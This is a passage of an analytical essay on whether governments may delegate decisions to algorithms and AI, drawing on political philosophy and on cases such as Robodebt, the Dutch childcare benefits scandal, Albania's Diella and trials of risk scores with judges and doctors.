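Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* starts from an argument for epistocracy, Estlund's term for rule by the knowledgeable. If some political decisions are better than others, regardless of who makes them, and some people are better at recognising which, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund set out this argument but rejected it, because he held that power over people needs a justification that they can understand and could reasonably accept.

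Danaher thinks the same trouble arises when governments favour software for its superior knowledge. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people in the system can do. This can happen without any machine seizing power. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both abilities. This concern is separate from privacy, because an agency could obtain everyone's consent to use their data and still reach decisions nobody understands.

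Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People used to store similar items together. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is a free shelf, which wastes less space, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that governments will end up in the same position through a series of sensible upgrades.

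He thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to find likely evaders. Telling them what the program does isn't enough, though he doesn't demand that citizens read the code. Trade secrets, rules that a machine has learned and nobody wrote, and layers of older software all make the factors hard to examine and challenge.

Unusually for a critic, Danaher also argues against dismantling these systems. Tax offices are short of staff, and software can catch evasion that they miss. He takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation may protect minorities from biased officials, and that some of the majority's unease may come from losing an advantage. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. A court would fail on procedure if it mistreated witnesses to get more accurate verdicts, and on results if it treated everyone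 with respect but reached disastrous verdicts. He therefore sees incomprehensible government as a serious drawback to weigh against others, not as an absolute bar to automation.

As one remedy, he considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant that explains official decisions, but he doubts it would help much, because people would come to defer to the assistant. This remedy is now easy to try, since anyone can paste a tax notice into a chatbot. It helps when the rules are public and complicated, but does little for someone whose tax office won't disclose why it chose her for an audit.

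The requirement that people understand the procedure is the most doubtful part of the argument. Hardly anyone can follow a whole modern tax code, yet few people think this makes income tax illegitimate. Danaher replies that existing deference to experts is a compromise that people should overcome if they can. He may be right, but that makes algocracy a worse case of an old problem. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that he oversimplifies, because opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of rights and duties. For instance, a claimant who can't find out why an agency refused her can't mount a proper appeal. If an official would rehear her case and give reasons, it would matter much less that the first decision was obscure.

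### Judges who could be defendants

Software that gave short, clear and true reasons would largely satisfy Danaher, but not Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019). The usual defence of human judges is that people catch errors machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect this defence to "wear thin" as the technology improves, so they look for one that doesn't depend on errors.

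Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They base this on a form of equality. In a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves. A juror who votes to convict could one day be on trial, and she judges the defendant as someone to whom the same thing could happen. A program can't judge from that position, because it can't go to prison or lose custody of a child.

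People resent legislators who exempt themselves from their own laws, even when the laws are good. Arguments about accuracy leave out this objection. It is entirely about who decides, so it is the kind of moral limit that Susskind thought could survive any improvement in machines.

Human judges often don't meet the role-reversal condition either. A citizen who sits as an immigration judge can't be deported, and no adult judge will ever be tried as a child. If role-reversal is necessary for legitimacy, immigration courts and juvenile courts have the same defect as a robot judge. A defender of the condition might point out that the immigration judge could have been born abroad, but she can only imagine being deported, because she faces no actual risk of it.

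Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversal is valuable as a means to further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If its purpose is to discourage human judges from being cruel or self-serving, for example, it may be unnecessary for software with no interests of its own. But the people who commission the software do have interests, and may be very remote from the defendants. One could apply the requirement to them instead, so that legislators who approve a sentencing program have to accept it for their own trials.

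Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy does seem to require someone who is entitled to punish and chooses not to. A program that cut one sentence in twenty at random would be running a lottery, and one that cut the sentences of defendants who show remorse would be applying another rule. If mercy does require a person, a humane legal system needs someone with the power to relent, but that person need not also find the facts or work out the sentence. Presidents and governors already pardon people whose trials they had no part in.

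### Skill in one sphere, power in another

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) offers a reason to limit AI's authority over people regardless of what machines are like. Walzer, an American political theorist, argued that different goods should be distributed on different grounds. Medical care should go to the sick, public offices to the qualified, and political power to those whom citizens choose. He accepted that some people could have much more of one good than others, but objected to their using it to get goods it gives them no claim to, as when a rich man buys a verdict.

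One of Walzer's cases is the town of Pullman, near Chicago. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built it for his workers in the 1880s and ran it as its owner, without an elected town government. The houses were good by the standards of the time. Walzer thought that owning a factory might entitle Pullman to its profits, but couldn't entitle him to govern the people who worked there. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered his company to sell the parts of the town it didn't need for manufacturing.

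Walzer treated knowledge in the same way. Plato had compared ruling a city to steering a ship, which passengers would sensibly leave to a trained navigator. Walzer answered that the passengers choose the port, even though they rely on the navigator's knowledge to reach it.

Tamar Sharon, a Dutch philosopher of technology, has applied Walzer's idea to the companies that moved from consumer electronics into health. In 2020 Apple and Google built software that let phones warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. It protected privacy by keeping the records on the phones. Britain and France wanted apps that sent data to a central database, but the companies wouldn't change their phones to make such apps run properly. Britain gave up its own design that June and adopted Apple and Google's.

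Many privacy experts welcomed Apple and Google's system for COVID-19 contact tracing. Sharon was concerned that the companies' skill in making phones had given them a say in public health policy, and that being right about privacy didn't entitle them to it. She calls such cases sphere transgressions. On her view, someone who argues that AI should run a finance ministry because AlphaFold succeeded is proposing a sphere transgression.

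Walzer's approach depends on people broadly agreeing about what each good is for, and they often don't. Americans have argued for decades over whether medical care is a need that the state should meet or a service to buy. The approach also gives stronger grounds for objecting to power that companies acquire by accident than to power that citizens grant on purpose. If a parliament debated openly and voted to let a program set tax rates, the program would have gained its power through politics, which is how Walzer thought power should be gained.

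### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues that for some decisions even such a vote would not be enough. Its "non-delegable core" consists of four kinds of decision that it would keep from machines: those that determine fundamental rights, coerce people, cannot be undone, or call for moral judgment in context. A human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding" them, a requirement that supervising from a distance or checking the results afterwards does not meet.

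Unlike Weizenbaum, who appeals to wisdom, the paper leaves open whether people judge better than machines. Its argument rests on accountability, which requires that somebody be responsible for a decision and that they can be punished, removed or overruled. An agency can log a program's outputs and inspect its logic, but can't hold the program responsible. In a democracy, authority passes from voters to parliament, then to a minister and then to an official. The paper argues that if software replaces the official, an affected person who traces the decision back will find no one in that position to hold responsible.

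*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* answers three objections. The first is that people write the rules, so decisions made under those rules are theirs. The paper replies that core decisions are those that rules can't settle beforehand. The second is that one AI system could check another, but this only postpones the question of who is responsible. The third, which the paper treats as the most serious, is that good software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. The paper agrees but says these are improvements in what the system does, while the core concerns who answers for it.

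That reply is sound, but it doesn't show that a human must be present at each decision. The paper describes an older form of government in which a minister was personally responsible for everything done under her authority, though she never saw most of the decisions. If she can answer for a clerk's decision, a law could presumably make her answer for a program's. The paper's best response is that responsibility for software tends to become unclear, because designers, buyers and overseers all blame one another. In Australia it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable for the unlawful debts of the Robodebt scheme. This is a strong reason to name the responsible person in advance, which parliaments can do.

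Even with a named minister, there would still be nobody to look at the case and decide it differently. That matters most for the paper's category of moral judgment in context, where the demand for a human presence is persuasive. The demand is less persuasive for a coercive decision that follows from a simple rule and a few undisputed facts.

The paper also recognises that human authority becomes harder to keep as a system improves, because officials have less reason to overrule it. An official who always defers to the system has in effect delegated the decision. Bail judges already face this problem, since most of them do worse than the algorithm when they overrule it. One possible solution is for the algorithm to forecast the risk and the judge to decide how much risk justifies jailing the particular defendant.

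Under a separate principle, on combining human judgment with machine capability, the paper acknowledges that refusing to use a capable system "also fails the public" when the system would materially improve people's lives. It doesn't explain what a government should do when the decision also belongs to the core. If keeping judges in charge of bail gave up even a quarter of the 41.9% cut in jailing from the New York simulation, about 100 of every 1,000 people now held would be in jail because a human made the decision. They might reasonably ask for a say in whether keeping judges in charge is worth that.

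### How much the core would cover

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* leaves the exact boundary of the core for others to work out, one field at a time. This is a large gap, because a decision belongs to the core if it meets any one of the four criteria, which are broad if read literally.

The British tax authority uses coercive power automatically when it charges people £100 for filing a tax return late. Roughly a million people miss the deadline each year. If an officer spent two minutes on each penalty, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 full-time staff. The authority could afford that, but two minutes leaves little time for judgment. Half an hour each would take about 300 staff, most of whom would only be confirming that returns were late. They would probably do more good by listening to people who say they had a good reason for filing late, such as being in hospital.

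The term "irreversible consequences" is even harder to limit. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can pay it back with interest, but can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. If one wrongful stoppage in 5,000 leads to an eviction, an official looking at a single case would call the decision reversible, but 100,000 such mistakes would cause about 20 evictions. Decisions about school places and the timing of traffic lights also have effects that nobody can reverse. The paper's footnote on fundamental rights suggests a narrower reading, since it refers to rights whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards. Applied to consequences, that standard would cover prison, deportation to a dangerous country and taking a child from her parents, but not most fines.

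Moral judgment in context is difficult to confine for a different reason: every rule has unclear cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, on whom the paper draws, used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. If every rule therefore belongs in the core, governments can automate almost nothing. If only the unclear cases belong there, somebody has to pick them out, which also takes judgment. For example, a program that penalises missed appointments may treat a woman who missed hers to attend her son's funeral as a routine case, because its form has no place to record the funeral.

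A simpler rule is to let software grant requests but leave refusals to people, as Medicare could do. This would work well for parking permits or routine tax refunds. It wouldn't work for places at a popular school, because giving a place to one child means refusing another.

The paper adds another layer of oversight for harm that appears only in the aggregate. A social network's decision to remove a single post rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of such decisions can change what a country is able to discuss. The paper recommends continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern, rather than human review of every decision. This seems right, and it could also suit the tax penalties. If the core were drawn too widely, overloaded officials would soon approve files without reading them, including the few that mattered most.

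### Authority from results

All these arguments assume that good results are not enough to justify power over people, which instrumental theories deny. Danaher doubts that anyone holds a pure version of such a theory, but the American philosopher Richard Arneson comes close. Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. On this view, power over others always needs a justification, and the best one is that it does them good. The view is most attractive if we consider people whose governments fail them. Parents whose child died because officials stole the clinic's budget may care very little about how those officials got their jobs.

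Joseph Raz gave a more moderate account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgment. Legitimacy can therefore vary by person and by subject. A drug regulator may have authority over most people but not over an expert pharmacologist. Software could easily qualify on some subjects, such as how much tax an employer should withhold from wages. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and anyone who thinks self-government is similar will include the national budget. People who accept Raz's theory could therefore still disagree about much of AI's role in government.

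Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applies the instrumental idea to AI. He argues that a society should settle its basic values through politics, and its government should then adopt the policies that best serve them. If AI becomes better than people at finding such policies in some areas, he thinks it should have the power to make policy there. He asks readers to imagine a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and produces decisions. In rigorous tests it makes better policy than human experts, with no major errors found, but nobody can discover how it works. He says that people should use the box if God had made it, and that it might be right to use a less than perfect AI too.

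Sætra replies to five objections to giving AI a role in government. People may need politics in order to flourish, but most of them take little part in it now. Government may need participation to be legitimate, but citizens would still debate values, which they might find easier to follow than policy details. Barring machines without morality from all decisions that affect human welfare would rule out even brake assistance in cars. People may be unable to follow the system's reasoning, but politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and can judge them by results. If something goes wrong, a human council or the system's makers could take responsibility. He adds that people must choose the fundamental goals, supervise the system, and keep a backup in case it fails or they want to reduce its role.

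Those conditions bring his position much closer to his critics' than his title suggests. His comparison is also fair, because he asks whether AI would improve on existing governments, not on an ideal democracy. But his division between values and policies has the same problem as Moor's rule about goals. Citizens who debated only "prosperity" and "fairness" would never discuss details such as how much weight a central bank gives to lost output.

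The story also assumes that people have tested the box's policies, which would be the hardest problem to solve. A chess program wins or loses within hours. If a country adopts the box's tax code and grows by 2% a year, nobody can observe how fast it would have grown otherwise, and it may take a decade to find out whether the schools got worse. Sætra concedes that ministers couldn't answer for AI as they now answer for civil servants, because they wouldn't control it in the same way. A council would have much the same difficulty, but it could at least answer for keeping the system in place, as a company's board answers for keeping its chief executive.

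According to a University of Oslo page on his work, he sees the argument partly as a challenge to people who value human involvement in politics. They may need new and stronger defences of it, and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI. Showing that machines make mistakes won't be enough if the mistakes become rare.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft. Rama said that decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make the tenders completely free of corruption. Corruption has long been an obstacle to Albania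 joining the European Union.

Diella was called a minister, but the president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to stand for parliament, which software is not, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Opposition members protested loudly when Diella's avatar addressed parliament by video that month.

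Parliament can question and remove the prime minister, who is responsible for Diella, so there is more accountability for the system than its title suggests. But Diella also moves influence over contracts from many ministries to a system under one politician. When it announced Diella, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent manipulation.

Awarding tenders is one of the easier tasks to delegate. A company chooses to bid, and losing doesn't force it to do anything. If an award is wrong, a court or review body can often cancel it or order compensation. Most tenders would therefore fall outside a narrow reading of the non-delegable core. Role-reversal is also a doubtful ideal here, since conflict-of-interest rules exist to stop officials who award contracts from also bidding. Software gains nothing from a bribe, which is an advantage over an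 official. Danaher's concern still applies, because a losing bidder needs to know how Diella scored the bids before it can challenge the result.

The larger difficulty is that much corruption happens before anyone scores a bid. Suppose a health ministry wants ambulances, and an official writes a specification that only his cousin's dealership can meet. Even a perfectly impartial program would choose the dealership, because only its bid meets the specification. To prevent this, Diella would have to write or check the specifications, which means deciding what kind of ambulance a rural hospital needs, a decision much closer to a minister's job than to checking documents.

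In December 2025, AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated suspected tender rigging. The investigation did not concern Diella's decisions, but AKSHI's staff build and maintain the system, so bidders asked to trust Diella also have to trust the agency.

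## Errors at scale, appeal and human review

An official who misunderstands a rule repeats the mistake on every file she handles, but her colleagues may well apply the rule correctly. If the software's designer misunderstands it, the mistake can affect every file in the country. Anyone affected then depends on contestability, the practical ability to have a decision re-examined and changed. A formal right of appeal provides little contestability if people have to prove the mistake themselves, or if winning takes years and changes nothing for others in the same position.

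Small mistakes are especially likely to go uncorrected. Suppose software wrongly bills 100,000 people A$300 each, and an appeal costs A$250 in lost wages and trouble and succeeds 60% of the time. Appealing gains A$180 on average, which is less than it costs, so most people will sensibly pay the bill. The agency then keeps close to A$30 million that it isn't owed, whereas a single company overcharged by that amount would sue.

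### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government searched for overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with income records from the tax office. Those records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings.

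| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The tax office's total and her report are both correct, but averaging adds A$1,000 of false income to every fortnight in which she claimed. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real test). The system would calculate that she was overpaid A$450 each fortnight and bill her for A$5,850. Averaging also lowers her income in the first half of the year, but that doesn't help her because she claimed nothing then.

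Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but the wrong one for casual workers, students with summer jobs and people who lose work. These groups are the most likely to claim these benefits.

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. It applied a fixed rule that a clerk could have applied by hand, so it is no evidence of how well AI would judge a benefit claim. It does show what can happen when an agency applies any faulty rule automatically and leaves the public to find the fault. Finding the fault might be harder with a learned model, because even an expert may struggle to say what rule the model has learned, whereas anyone can see what is wrong with averaging once it is explained.

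Automation sped up the process and shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often asking employers for payslips. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to explain the discrepancies themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the department treated the averaged figure as their income and took what it calculated they owed from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

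The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The average claim was about A$4,100 per person.

People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous rulings against averaging at the first level of the administrative tribunal. But the tribunal did not publish those rulings, and each decided only one case. The department could accept a ruling against it, cancel that debt and keep sending the same letter to everyone else. If 5% of 400,000 people with unlawful debts appeal and all of them win, 380,000 people still have unlawful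 debts.

In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato and stopped relying on averaged income alone. In 2020 it decided to reduce the averaged debts to zero. A class action settlement of A$112 million followed in 2021.

### What the royal commission found

According to the royal commission's 2023 report, which Beach quotes at length, lawyers at the social services department warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the scheme would need legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said that no legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the advice had changed.

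The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also described heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before averaging stopped. It found that a later minister, Alan Tudge, had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage complaints, which it called an abuse of power. Both men rejected the findings against them. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

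Documents the commission made public allowed the claimants to reopen the 2021 settlement and argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

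Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for the fixed payments, and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones. Someone the department wrongly billed in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for full compensation. About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement (The New Daily, 2026), well under a third of those with unlawful debts. The same report puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

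### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve machine learning, though people often blame the model too much. The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on earlier applications to give each new one a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International reported that the officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications were given no reasons for the scores.

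Officials also pursued parents without using the model. An anti-fraud team targeted childcare agencies it suspected and treated their customers as probable cheats. In the best-known case, in 2014, it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberately or grossly negligent, which prevented them from repaying in instalments they could afford.

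The law made each of these decisions far more damaging. If a family had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that it had paid €300 of its own share of the childcare bill, the tax authority took the law to mean that the family had to repay the whole €10,000. Many Dutch parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. In Australia, the tribunal often agreed with claimants, but the department carried on anyway.

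A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, most of whom qualify for at least €30,000.

The share of the harm caused by the model is hard to estimate. The model caused part of the discrimination, but most of the financial ruin came from the repayment rule and from the officials and judges who enforced it for years. If officials had picked applications at random, the checks would have fallen less heavily on foreign parents, but a family with €300 missing would still have owed €10,000. The biased selection would still have been wrong if the law had allowed the authority to reclaim only the €300, but it would have ruined far fewer people.

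### A risk score with better results

A similar score seems to have helped children in Colorado. Child protection workers in one large county meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and can visit only about 30% of the families. The county gave them a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of entering foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the service.

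Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested the scoring tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could see the tool's scores for some households but not others. They consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available, and were free to ignore it. The researchers then used statewide hospital records to track what happened to the children.

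Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, combining six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. The trial is good evidence that the tool did no overall harm, and reasonable evidence that it prevented some. Gaps in harm between groups of children also narrowed, but most of those results could be due to chance, and fewer than 4% of the children were Black.

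The workers investigated the same number of families as before but chose them better, and they did not simply follow the scores. Their meeting notes suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, they had more time to discuss the new allegation, which the tool had no access to. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is indirect because the county could not legally or practically let the software decide.

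The tool has a good record on outcomes, but that tells us less about whether families can contest its scores. Families the service decides not to visit often never learn that anyone reported them. The full list of possible inputs is public, but the county and the designers have agreed not to disclose which ones the final model uses, so a parent who thinks her score is unfair would have trouble showing it.

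### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Dutch officials reviewed the model's high scores, but the parents still suffered. Even so, governments tend to answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will check them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that rely on some version of this promise. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

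Green thinks none of these offers much protection. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve them with a click. Employees with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have frequently overridden advice to release defendants, sometimes more often when the defendant was Black. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight. A common proposal is to explain the software's output to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

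He sees a basic mismatch in the reviewer's job. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to notice when its predictions are wrong. Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let *w* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of the software's correct decisions that she spoils by overriding them. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

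*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *s*.

Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct decisions. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases, review cuts the error rate to 14.4%. If the software is wrong in only 5%, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 5.9%. Moor's driverless cars, which crash more when passengers can take the controls, are an extreme case. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer's corrections mostly prevent wrongful evictions and her mistakes mostly cause short delays, she may be well worth having even when the software is wrong in only 5% of cases.

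Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and then takes the blame for its errors. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score on the condition that they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about its accuracy.

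Green would make agencies justify each system before adopting it. An agency would have to show in writing that the decision suits an algorithm, and test whether its staff make better decisions with the tool than without it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. If a decision needs little discretion and the tool has proved trustworthy, Green would let the software do most of the deciding. He warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. Britain's penalties for late tax returns are probably one such case.

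Most of his evidence, though, comes from people who had to second-guess a prediction. In an appeal, the claimant often brings information that the software never had. An official reviewing a Robodebt needed only the payslips, a few minutes and permission to cancel the debt. The Colorado workers also had information that the software lacked, because they had read the allegation. Human review is therefore much more promising where the reviewer has new information than where she tries to make a better prediction from the same data.

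### Experiments with judges and doctors

The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court offers some support to both Green's critics and his supporters. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score based on nine factors such as past convictions. Judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time when it was available. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI advice in criminal courts, report that providing the recommendation made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions in either direction.

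*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), one of the papers that analyse the trial, found that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have led to worse cash bail decisions. That seems to conflict with the New York simulation, in which an algorithm easily beat the judges. But the New York algorithm was much more sophisticated than a points score, and the trial covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note, and that judge may have been unusually good.

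Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on algorithmic tools. Judges often override them, and in one American study the tool's influence faded over time. Overrides can improve decisions if the judge knows what to look for. The minority of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely than other judges to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

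Doctors have shown the opposite weakness in laboratory studies, where they have followed wrong suggestions they believed came from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%.

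Those figures can go into the formula for review. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a very experienced radiologist who corrects 46% of its errors reduces the total only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 2.4% of its correct suggestions. For an inexperienced radiologist, who corrects 20%, the limit is about 1%. A real hospital would not keep a system that was wrong as often as the one in the experiment, but radiologists might check a more reliable system even less carefully.

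*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. People also deferred more when the advice was harder to check.

Doctors can fail to use good advice too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but chance could easily explain the difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. If those scores carried over to real patients, which is far from certain, keeping the physician in charge would have lost most of the benefit.

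There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assessed patients for the specialists they were about to see. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists weren't copying its assessments. But the analysis doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because it only compared notes and didn't deliberately give doctors wrong assessments, as the mammogram experiment had.

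Human review can fail because people trust the software too much or too little, and you can't tell from a reviewer's job title which will happen. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, is encouraging partly because it measured radiologists and software working together. An agency that promises human review could test its reviewers and software together before it starts, as Green recommends, by mixing some cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

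### People make mistakes at scale too

A defender of automation can fairly object that even if each caseworker makes few mistakes, a system of ten thousand caseworkers makes many. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list many studies of judges working without software. Asylum judges in the same system differ enormously in how often they grant protection, although cases are assigned at random. Some sequences of rulings suggest that judges become less likely to rule one way simply because they ruled that way in the previous case. In an experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best described three-quarters of the participants' decisions, though judges say they weigh many more.

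These errors can be harder to correct than a computer's. Suppose two asylum judges each decide 1,000 similar cases, and one grants 60% while the other grants 20%. At least 400 of the second judge's applicants would have had a different result under the first judge's standard, but nobody can say which 400, or which judge was right. Each refusal may be carefully reasoned and look sound on appeal. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of cases, which a refused applicant has no means of doing.

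Software can make it easy to compare cases and find those that share an error. Once the Australian government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it and cancel them as a group. The Dutch authorities have had a much harder task because they have to work out what officials did to each family, often from incomplete files. They introduced a flat payment of €30,000 partly because individual assessments were taking so long.

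This is a real advantage of automation, but only if the agency records how it reached each decision and wants to use those records. In the Robodebt scheme, the records existed for years before anyone in power wanted to use them. The scheme also spread one error across the country faster than any group of officials could have. A claimant who gets a careless official can hope for a better one next time, but the software will keep giving her the same answer until somebody changes the rule.

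For that reason, an appeal against a decision made by software needs to be able to correct the rule the software applied as well as the individual decision. An agency that loses could be required either to appeal to a higher court, whose ruling would be public and binding, or to recheck every decision made in the same way. It could also be required to stop collecting disputed debts in the meantime. These requirements would be expensive when a tribunal gets the law wrong, and officials would sometimes appeal just to gain time. Without them, though, an agency can keep applying a rule that a tribunal has rejected. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Australian tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept sending the letters for another two and a half years.

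## Whether a delegation can be taken back

A delegation is reversible if people can, in practice, take the power back and exercise it again. This requires people who can still do the work, and people with enough leverage to make whoever controls the system give it up. The Australian government could abandon income averaging in 2019 because people still knew how to check a claim against payslips, and because claimants, lawyers and journalists could make ministers give way. A parliament may keep the legal right to switch a system off but find that nobody can do the work.

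### Whether people keep the skill

The best-known evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

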